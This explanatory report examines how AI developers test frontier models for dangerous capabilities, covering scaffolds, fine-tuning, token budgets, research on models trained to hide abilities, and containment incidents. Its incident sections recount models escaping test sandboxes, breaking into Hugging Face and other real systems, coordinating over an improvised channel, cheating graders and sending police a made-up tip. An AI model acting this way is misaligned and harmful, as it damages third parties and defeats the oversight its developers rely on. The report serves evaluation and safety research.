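Hacking tests had the same problem. Anthropic found no public benchmark hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws), so it had the model search for unknown flaws in real software and write exploits for them. Two harder academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared soon afterwards.

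Evidence from outside the laboratory filled some of the gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that 21 notable organisations had disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. It also reported Mozilla's view that Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. These partners used their own tools on their own code, which is strong elicitation. But more people were also looking for flaws, and the partners had received free use of the model, so neither the counts nor the praise measures the model alone.

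The following results for 2026 models come from very different set-ups and do not form a ranking.

| Model and test | Reported set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, speeding up a program | Best result counts | 399 times faster |
| Claude Mythos 5, CyScenarioBench | One attempt; the whole scenario must succeed | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.5, CyScenarioBench | One attempt; the whole scenario must succeed | 26% |
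| Anthropic's internal Model 2, diagnosing research problems | Without problems that Mythos Preview reliably solves | 62.8% |
| Astra, 20 recent flaws in a browser component | Access level meant for approved defenders | Far more successful exploits than GPT-5.6 Sol |

As its scored tasks became less useful, Anthropic relied more on judgement. On February 10, 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Opus 4.5, it had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model, so that its precautions would not depend on those assessments alone.

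One of the subjective sources was a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found flaws in the survey, including a miscounted response. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised no objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence but found the evidence itself inadequate. It recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer choices, and called for evidence that would give earlier notice of faster progress.

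In the survey, Anthropic asked staff whether the model could replace a junior researcher "with modest scaffolding or tooling improvements". Anthropic could have tested part of this elicitation question by building the improvements and giving the model a junior researcher's work. A later survey, on Mythos Preview, had 18 respondents, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, so each person's answer accounted for more than five percentage points of the result.

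### Replacing the staff or doubling the pace

Under the current policy, either of two developments would cross the research threshold. One is Anthropic's models becoming able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably has to do with automated research.

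For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate. It compares this rate both with what it would have expected without much help from AI and with the fastest progress it had seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. A doubling caused by more staff or computing power alone would not count.

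Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

The threshold concerns the rate of progress, not how much each researcher gets done. *Autonomy Threat Models* reports Anthropic's view that making researchers about four times as productive would not double the rate of progress, because research has diminishing returns. In an invented example where progress grows with the 0.4th power of productivity, a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, and a sixfold gain would roughly double it. A scaffold that raised the productivity gain from fourfold to sixfold would then take the company across the threshold with no change to the model. Whether the threshold is crossed therefore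 depends heavily on the exponent, which no test of the model can measure.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold. Its research was significantly faster with AI but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that this was partly because tests based on set tasks no longer captured the gains.

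Anthropic did have one new scored test, CoBench. As Mowshowitz describes it, a model must find the underlying cause of research and engineering problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. It resembles the OpenAI test built from past delays. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve and treated a score of 85% as a sign that a model could replace its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, scored 62.8%. To reach 85%, Model 2 would have to solve about 60% of the problems it currently fails.

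It is odd that Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained, and the selection should have favoured it by removing the problems that Mythos Preview solved most reliably. Chance, different settings or a real weakness could each explain the result. The test also covers only part of a researcher's job, because someone else has already chosen the problem and established that it has an answer.

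Anthropic also tracks an index that combines many benchmarks. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on this index, a lead that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress, but 12.5 points above it on CoBench. He suspects that Anthropic did not give Model 2 broad general skills because it was meant for internal work. If so, a general index could greatly understate the improvement in models that speed up research.

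Anthropic's remaining evidence came from interviews and from how its staff work. A substantial number of its engineers thought that models might fully replace junior employees within several months. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, by the company's figures, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase and engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Staff also thought Claude's code had gone from "somewhat worse" than people's in late 2025 to about equal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

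Eight times as much code may really have come with less than twice the progress. Researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish or for computing power, and some of the extra code may be worth little. But this gap makes the judgement hard to check, because the figures that are easiest to count, such as the amount of code, are a poor guide to progress, which the threshold depends on.

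Anthropic regards the doubling as an early warning of self-reinforcing progress that would bring a gain of between a thousandfold and ten billionfold in one year. At the ninefold annual rate in Anthropic's own example, a gain of that size would take roughly three to ten years.

### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic wrote on November 2, in an amendment to its IPO prospectus, that it might soon meet the threshold. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that the company had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still assessing the data. Anthropic also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible.

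Eight days later, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

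The words "or expect" in the policy allow this, and they are useful. A company that waited to measure a doubling over a whole year would learn of it after much of the acceleration had happened. Declaring the threshold met early is also the cautious choice, and an expectation, unlike a test, can account for scaffolds that nobody has built yet.

Outside review is mandatory only for reports that cover a model over the research threshold, but Anthropic's November conclusion was about the company's progress. Read literally, the policy might therefore not require a review until a particular model crosses the threshold. Anthropic could resolve this ambiguity by treating the November conclusion as enough to require one.

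### What a scaffolding promise is worth when the evidence is everyday use

Everyday use can reveal more about a model than a test, as with Google DeepMind's exception for machine learning research. Anthropic's researchers also work with a model for months, on problems that weren't chosen for ease of scoring. Once a model is widely used inside the company, a promise to test it with a good scaffold adds little to what staff already know about its value for research.

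The promise matters more before that point. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's review of a model before internal use is much shorter and consists mostly of discussions among key staff, with evidence largely from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic handled Model 2 carefully, starting with limited use in places with better controls. But until a model has been used in daily work, a test with a strong scaffold is the best direct evidence of what it might do. A model that speeds up research would also have its first effect during internal use.

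Use at work also leaves large areas untested. Researchers who ask Claude to fix a training run learn nothing about whether it could plan an attack on a power grid, and no responsible company would want them to try that in their ordinary work. Everyday use can't replace deliberate testing for weapons and hacking, except in the work of people who defend against attacks.

Measuring a rate of progress requires a different commitment. If weak scaffolds understate every model by the same proportion, the measured rate of growth is still correct. But if the scaffold changes with each model, Anthropic would need two series of scores to separate the model's progress from the scaffold's, one with a fixed scaffold and one with the best available. The scores with the best scaffold would show how fast the whole system is improving, and the gap between the two series would show how much of that improvement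 comes from the scaffold.

The shift could hurt outsiders most. They can rerun a public benchmark with their own scaffold, and some do, but they cannot rerun a year of work inside Anthropic. For this kind of evidence, letting an independent reviewer question staff and examine records of the work would help outsiders more than any clause about scaffolds.

### Astra and "the right tools and access"

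For OpenAI's model Astra, the evidence still came mainly from deliberate tests. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It then tightened security without waiting for proof, which is sensible when early tests may have missed something.

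Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The definition does not mention tools. OpenAI added the phrase about the right tools and access on September 1, when it concluded that Astra met the threshold. It also said the model worked "without a person guiding each step". This is a weaker condition than no human intervention, because a person could still choose the target, set up the scaffold and restart a failed run.

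Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, disclosed between June and August. On this version, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

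These results required tools, because a model that can only write text cannot run a browser, watch it crash and try again. The access level also mattered. OpenAI notes that its published results reflect Daybreak Blue, the access it gives to approved defenders, not the default version. The Critical designation therefore describes Astra together with a set of tools and permissions. Fortune (2026) described the ability as one that Astra has "under the right conditions".

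OpenAI did not say in the announcement which scaffold it used, how many attempts Astra had or what they cost, and left further details of its testing to the system card. These omissions hardly matter for the designation, because a model that has broken out of a hardened browser can do so, however many attempts it took. But they affect how worried anyone else should be. A great many people could do the same with a stolen copy if Astra needed only the sort of coding agent that any customer can download, and far fewer could if it needed months of work by OpenAI's specialists on a private scaffold.

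The details matter much more for the models that OpenAI placed below Critical, because such a rating depends on what a model failed to do with the tools it had. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. The comparison on the 20 recent flaws suggests that Astra is a real advance, but OpenAI did not say whether both models used the same scaffold or how large a budget each had. Because Astra needs fewer tokens, a fixed budget would favour it. OpenAI could test the older rating by giving GPT-5.6 Sol the best scaffold it built for Astra and enough tokens to make up for the older model's lower efficiency.

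## Experiments on how much fine-tuning and scaffolding add

Skipping a technique makes testers miss more in some subjects than in others. In published experiments, removing refusals and adding a web browser produced most of the gain in biology. Hacking scores kept rising as models worked for longer. When researchers trained models to hide an ability, training them on correct examples was the most reliable way to recover it.

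### Putting techniques on one scale

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), published three months after Anthropic's first policy, was an early attempt to compare techniques. It expressed the benefit of each technique as an equivalent increase in training compute, the amount of computing used to train a model.

To calculate a technique's compute-equivalent gain, researchers test a model with and without the technique. They then estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that reaches the higher score without the technique, and divide that by the compute used to train the original model. If a web browser raises a model's score as much as training with five times the compute would have, the browser's gain is 5.

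Davidson and colleagues searched other papers, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a small model using a technique beat a large one without it. In one case, a small model wrote 100 answers to each maths problem and a copy trained to judge answers picked the best. This did better than a model trained with about 26 times as much compute, so the technique improved performance more than increasing the small model's training compute about 26-fold would have.

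Without such a pair, they sometimes assumed that a score rises by the same amount each time compute grows by the same factor. In another maths study, a model with about 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher, so they estimated that a technique that added 8 points was equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. Under the same assumption, one combination of techniques was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.2 million, and they warned that some of these estimates seemed implausibly high.

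| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a web browser | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 | None | 10 times higher |
| An agent scaffold that searches through possible actions | More than 10 | None | About 80 times higher |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
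| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, more than 67 in maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

Anthropic's first policy counted a model as dangerous if spending less than 1% of its training cost on further work could make it dangerous. In the survey, seven of the eleven entries that involved fine-tuning used less than 1% of training compute. Those seven percentages add up to about 0.96%, although they come from different models. Anthropic's 1% was therefore a reasonable guess at what a serious effort would require, though it would have excluded the work on scientific text, which had one of the largest gains.

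The survey's cost figures leave out staff time. One technique used only about 0.001% of training compute, but people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which probably took more than a thousand hours.

The results give less support to Anthropic's sixfold buffer, which left a factor of only 1.5 for anything the testers missed. Most of the techniques were worth more than a factor of 5 on the tests where they helped, so missing just one could far exceed that allowance. However, these gains are often confined to one kind of task, while more training improves a model at almost everything. Developers have also since trained models to reason step by step, so testers can't expect the same gain from asking them to do so.

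### Training gpt-oss for the worst case

OpenAI tested the effect of fine-tuning directly in August 2025, before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained one version of the model to do as well as possible in biology and another in hacking. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

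For biology, they rewarded the model for answering harmful questions instead of refusing, gave it practice with a web browser and trained it on specialist material. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. The trained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although some of the training had targeted that weakness.

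Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help. The trained version scored one point higher than a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models scored about the same on average.

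In hacking, the training made little difference. After training on 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions, the model's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints, and neither did o3. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. The trained model did not try the browser 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

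Most of gpt-oss's failures in hacking were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, which may explain why more training on hacking added so little. Training it on a stronger model's successful solutions, or having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps, added no more than four points.

Repeated attempts would have raised the model's success rate more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but the defenders of a live system would probably notice.

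The study could still have underestimated the danger because the scaffolds were simple, the training sets were small, and the team did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The team also did not give competing open models the same training, so the study could have understated what attackers could already do with those models.

METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions for better elicitation or additional tests that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. The time limit favoured quick additions over slow ones, such as the larger training sets that the study lacked. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the recommendations the company implemented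 in an appendix. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High level in biology or hacking.

The comparison with o3 supports this conclusion, because o3 scored higher on most tests even though it had not had the same extra training. But the study did not measure how that training would affect o3. OpenAI had not promised to test this, because it kept o3's weights private.

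### When a little training recovers a hidden ability

Fine-tuning is also useful when a model may be doing badly on purpose. Researchers can study this with password-locked models, whose abilities they know from the start. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

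A few good examples were often enough to recover a locked ability. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, training many times on a single correct example usually recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains so little information. Training on one kind of problem could also unlock the ability to solve other kinds, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

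The method worked less well when the examples were poor, and if many were wrong, adding more did not restore the full ability. When the researchers could recognise good answers but not supply them, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability, provided the examples were not too poor. The hardest case would be a model whose hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write the examples. If a model can find security flaws that expert hackers miss, for example, testers may have no better solution to show it.

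Later experiments made the task harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and a second team tried to find out which. The second team spent up to 160 hours studying prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

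Training on one correct example from the same test still recovered the full hidden performance of both models. One model hid only its skill at hacking competitions, and its score there rose by 35 points. But the researchers did this after the game, during which the team had run out of time to set up training for tasks that involve tools and had classified the model as honest. Training on other subjects had not helped with this model, though it did help with the one that hid its abilities more widely.

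Removing refusals did not recover either model's hidden ability. The team trained the models until they refused almost nothing, and the models' scores on other tests mostly fell. Some earlier studies had succeeded with such training, often using examples much closer to the test. A helpful-only model may therefore still hide an ability. Anthropic reported that its helpful-only snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes underperformed on harmful biology tasks.

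Honest models sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 points on a set of science questions. A rise in score is therefore poor evidence that a model was hiding something. But testers deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold need to know how well it can do, so the higher score is more useful to them, whatever the reason for the lower one.

### Why trial and reward can fail

Reinforcement learning can't reward good answers that a model never produces during training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to exploit this limit by underperforming on particular biology and AI research tasks.

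One of these models passed about 65% of the checks on a set of programming tasks, but only about 20% when the task contained a sign that it came from a safety test. Reinforcement learning did not raise the lower figure. During training, a similar model got worse at biology questions that contained such a sign but kept improving on those without one. Anyone who saw only the test results could have concluded that the models lacked these abilities.

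When trained on correct examples, the biology model recovered after 10 training steps and the programming model after about 100. Testers would not always have such good examples, and Jang and colleagues left training on easier tasks or weaker models' answers to future work. Other models could also identify the two models by reading their outputs.

The gpt-oss study relied mainly on reinforcement learning, so in principle it could have missed an ability that the model was hiding. This is somewhat less of a concern for hacking, where training on a stronger model's solutions did not help either. Wallace and colleagues do not report a similar check in biology.

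These experiments show what a model can do after researchers have trained it to underperform, but not that released models behave this way. Jang and colleagues found that leading models can reason about holding back when they know enough about their training, and do so more often when they work out the details for themselves. But the models were less inclined to act on this reasoning.

If a model did act on it, a promise to fine-tune would be much more useful when it covered training on correct examples of the same task, especially for weapons work, where everyday use provides little check.

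The reassuring results may also depend on how easy the test models are to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that prompting and further training easily recover what older password-locked models hide, so it introduces test models that are more resistant to both. Success with an older model may reflect a weak lock more than a strong method. Testers checking their own methods, as METR suggested in 2024, should now use harder models than those available then.

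### The same model in different scaffolds

The effect of changing a scaffold ranges from zero to almost 30 points. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a simple loop of thinking and acting, the second wrote a plan before starting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

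On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points but GPT-5.5's by only 6. Starace had predicted before the experiment that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. The results did not support this, since the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the two elaborate scaffolds.

The 28-point difference leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting those runs as failures cuts it to 14 points. The simple scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. Starace turned off the models' reasoning modes to save money, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than it would be in a normal test.

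Scaffolds seem to matter less in programming. METR (2026) compared its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI tuned for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Claude Code was ahead in 50.7% of statistical resamples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex was ahead in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

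METR also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, which hardly changed its preliminary time horizon estimate. One possible reason is that tools like Claude Code are designed for a person to check in from time to time. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR did not test the version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex, but doubted that using it would more than double the time horizon.

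*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a similar pattern for three other coding scaffolds. For a given model, the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. If testers set a tight limit on tokens, a scaffold that uses many tokens could score much lower than the others, even if it did equally well without the limit.

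Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that some scaffolds help one model and hinder another. A company that tests every new model in the scaffold that suited the last one may therefore underestimate what the new one can do.

### Letting the model work for longer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of larger inference compute budgets across several subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five sets of tasks. Each model made five attempts at each task with feedback on whether each answer was right, and five without. The researchers used the same scaffold throughout, let the models submit new answers, and summarised earlier work when the transcript grew too long.

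The next table compares their budgets with the largest in common use. The last column shows the points gained per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming each tenfold increase adds the same number of points.

| Tasks | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
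| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | About 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the token budget rose by little more than a third, and the scores of all six models were still rising when the tokens ran out. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times larger added almost nothing. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems, and gains varied widely between models.

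Letting models submit further answers raised scores in all five sets, by 14 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 on TerminalBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 points when the models were told whether they were right and 9 when they were not. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain, since a model got credit for any correct answer it gave along the way. The 25-point gain better indicates how much repeated attempts would help with hacking, because attackers can see whether an attempt has worked.

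Larger token budgets have a particularly clear effect in hacking. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's tests of ten models on 71 hacking challenges, where every model was still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of the same size takes about twice as many additional tokens as the last. If a doubling added 4 points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would add about 17.

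AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with 2.5 million tokens, the leading models could complete hacking tasks that take a person about two hours, with an 80% chance of success. With 50 million tokens, that rose to about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set would take a person 12 hours, according to another AISI analysis. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

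AISI also found that an agent needs more tokens for tasks that take people longer. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which often include the most dangerous ones. If the score is still rising when the agent reaches the limit, it reflects the company's choice of limit as much as the model's ability.

### Which techniques matter most, and for how long

| Subject of the test | What added most | What added little |
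|---|---|---|
| Biology | Removing refusals; a web browser | Taking the most popular of several answers |
| Hacking | More tokens; repeated attempts | Extra training and a browser, for gpt-oss |
| Software engineering | Submitting further answers | Switching between established coding scaffolds |
| Research with files and the web | A scaffold that plans, for some models | The choice of scaffold, for GPT-5.5 |
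| Any ability a model hides | Training on a correct example of the same task | Prompting; removing refusals |

The results in the biology row come mainly from one 2025 model, and the browser result may not hold for a model that already searches well. Even so, OpenAI's promise of a low-refusal version covers the most important step for biology. Google DeepMind's newer reference to inference compute is the closest match for hacking, although it doesn't specify an amount. None of the three companies promises to train the model on correct examples, which would best reveal a hidden ability in a model whose weights stay private.

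Better scaffolds may now improve programming performance less than they used to. Starace cites an earlier study in which stronger elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a coding test from 33% to 62%. METR found no clear difference between scaffolds for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The comparison isn't fair, because the earlier study compared weak elicitation with strong, while METR compared scaffolds that were all reasonably good. Still, a basic scaffold now seems to elicit most of these models' programming ability. The results for Opus 4.7 suggest that this does not hold for every kind of work.

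AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the past year, the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper when AISI measured it with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A company that kept the same token budget from one model to the next would therefore underestimate both the newest model's ability and the speed of progress.

It is unclear whether fine-tuning for a dangerous skill still adds much to the strongest private models. The gpt-oss hacking result suggests that heavy training before release leaves less for fine-tuning to add, but that model was weaker than o3 and is now far behind the frontier. A developer could settle the question for its own models by repeating the gpt-oss study on one of them.

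## Incidents caused by testing models with fewer safeguards

Longer runs and repeated attempts raise hacking scores more than other techniques do, but they also give a capable model more time and more chances to do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Anthropic then found that its own models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and in October it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Both companies have since published detailed rules for containing models during tests, but neither has changed its public commitments on elicitation.

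### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the classifiers it uses in its products because it wanted to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities", as its Preparedness Framework broadly requires. The models had no direct internet access.

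The models got out anyway and searched for the answers. Over several days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, including test solutions. They also took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

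The hardest tasks caused most of the trouble. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another through an improvised channel. The models involved were also using an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, but continued because they expected the grader to check how they had found it as well. The grader didn't check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

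An OpenAI team saw signs of unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed its hacking tests. It discovered the full extent of the activity only after another alert on July 19. Hugging Face had announced three days earlier that an AI agent had broken in.

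OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had therefore based its precautions on an estimate that the test was supposed to check. It would be safer to contain every model as if it would perform better than expected.

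### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. It deactivated and encrypted the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held its largest planned run for longer, restarting that run on August 28 under new security requirements.

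Tests that run untrusted code now need stronger isolation, and OpenAI has separated systems so that a breach of one should not give access to the others. Automated monitors check the models' reasoning and actions, using about a fifth as much computing as the models themselves. When a monitor raises a top-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

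OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but an incident is easier to recognise after a month of studying it, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different.

It also built tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with decoys around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. If this result holds outside a simulation, better training could make strong elicitation safer without hiding the ability testers want to measure.

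### Anthropic's reviews from July to October

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in total. The models were working in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing partner, and had been told they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

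The models still had their safety training, so they were not helpful-only models, but Anthropic had left off its classifiers and usual monitoring. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and took back part of its first explanation, which had called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It now thought that the models had also ignored evidence that their targets were real and pursued their task recklessly. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

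Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers less serious behaviour in a wider range of work. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed restricted or paid data, and worked around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

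In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic did not notice for more than two months. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic has also moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others.

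Bot Mutiny relays a report that Google had a similar problem in May, when its Gemini model entered the websites of three real companies during a security test. Google says the model stopped each time.

### The case for limiting elicitation

One response is to test less aggressively, or to use the strongest methods only in closed settings. Anthropic observes that hacking evaluations reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times, so an accident that is rare in any single run becomes likely overall.

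Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, trying 1,000 tasks once each would carry a 4% chance of at least one such incident, and trying each task ten times would raise it to about 35%. The real risk is spread much less evenly across tasks, since four of the six runs came from the same faulty test, but more attempts still clearly increase the chance of an incident.

The case for running tests in closed settings is much stronger than the case for weaker elicitation. OpenAI's tests lacked several protections, and restoring some of them would not necessarily lower a model's score.

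| Protection missing or reduced in OpenAI's tests | Would restoring it hide the model's ability? |
|---|---|
| Refusals of hacking requests | Yes |
| Classifiers that block hacking | Yes, unless they only record what they detect |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | No, unless it stops legitimate attempts |
| The scaffold and standing instructions used in ChatGPT | Possibly |

OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions (last row). It did not report how this affected their scores, which would be worth testing. If the scores barely changed, testers could get most of the safety with little effect on the results. If they fell sharply, the safer set-up would be a poor way to measure hacking ability.

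Weakening the hacking tests would also not have prevented all of these incidents. The false police tip came from a small model doing routine web tasks, when nobody was trying to elicit a dangerous capability.

### The case that weaker tests would have missed something

OpenAI drew a different lesson from its incident. Earlier tests by the UK's AI Security Institute had suggested that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long, complex attacks. OpenAI said the break-in "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings".

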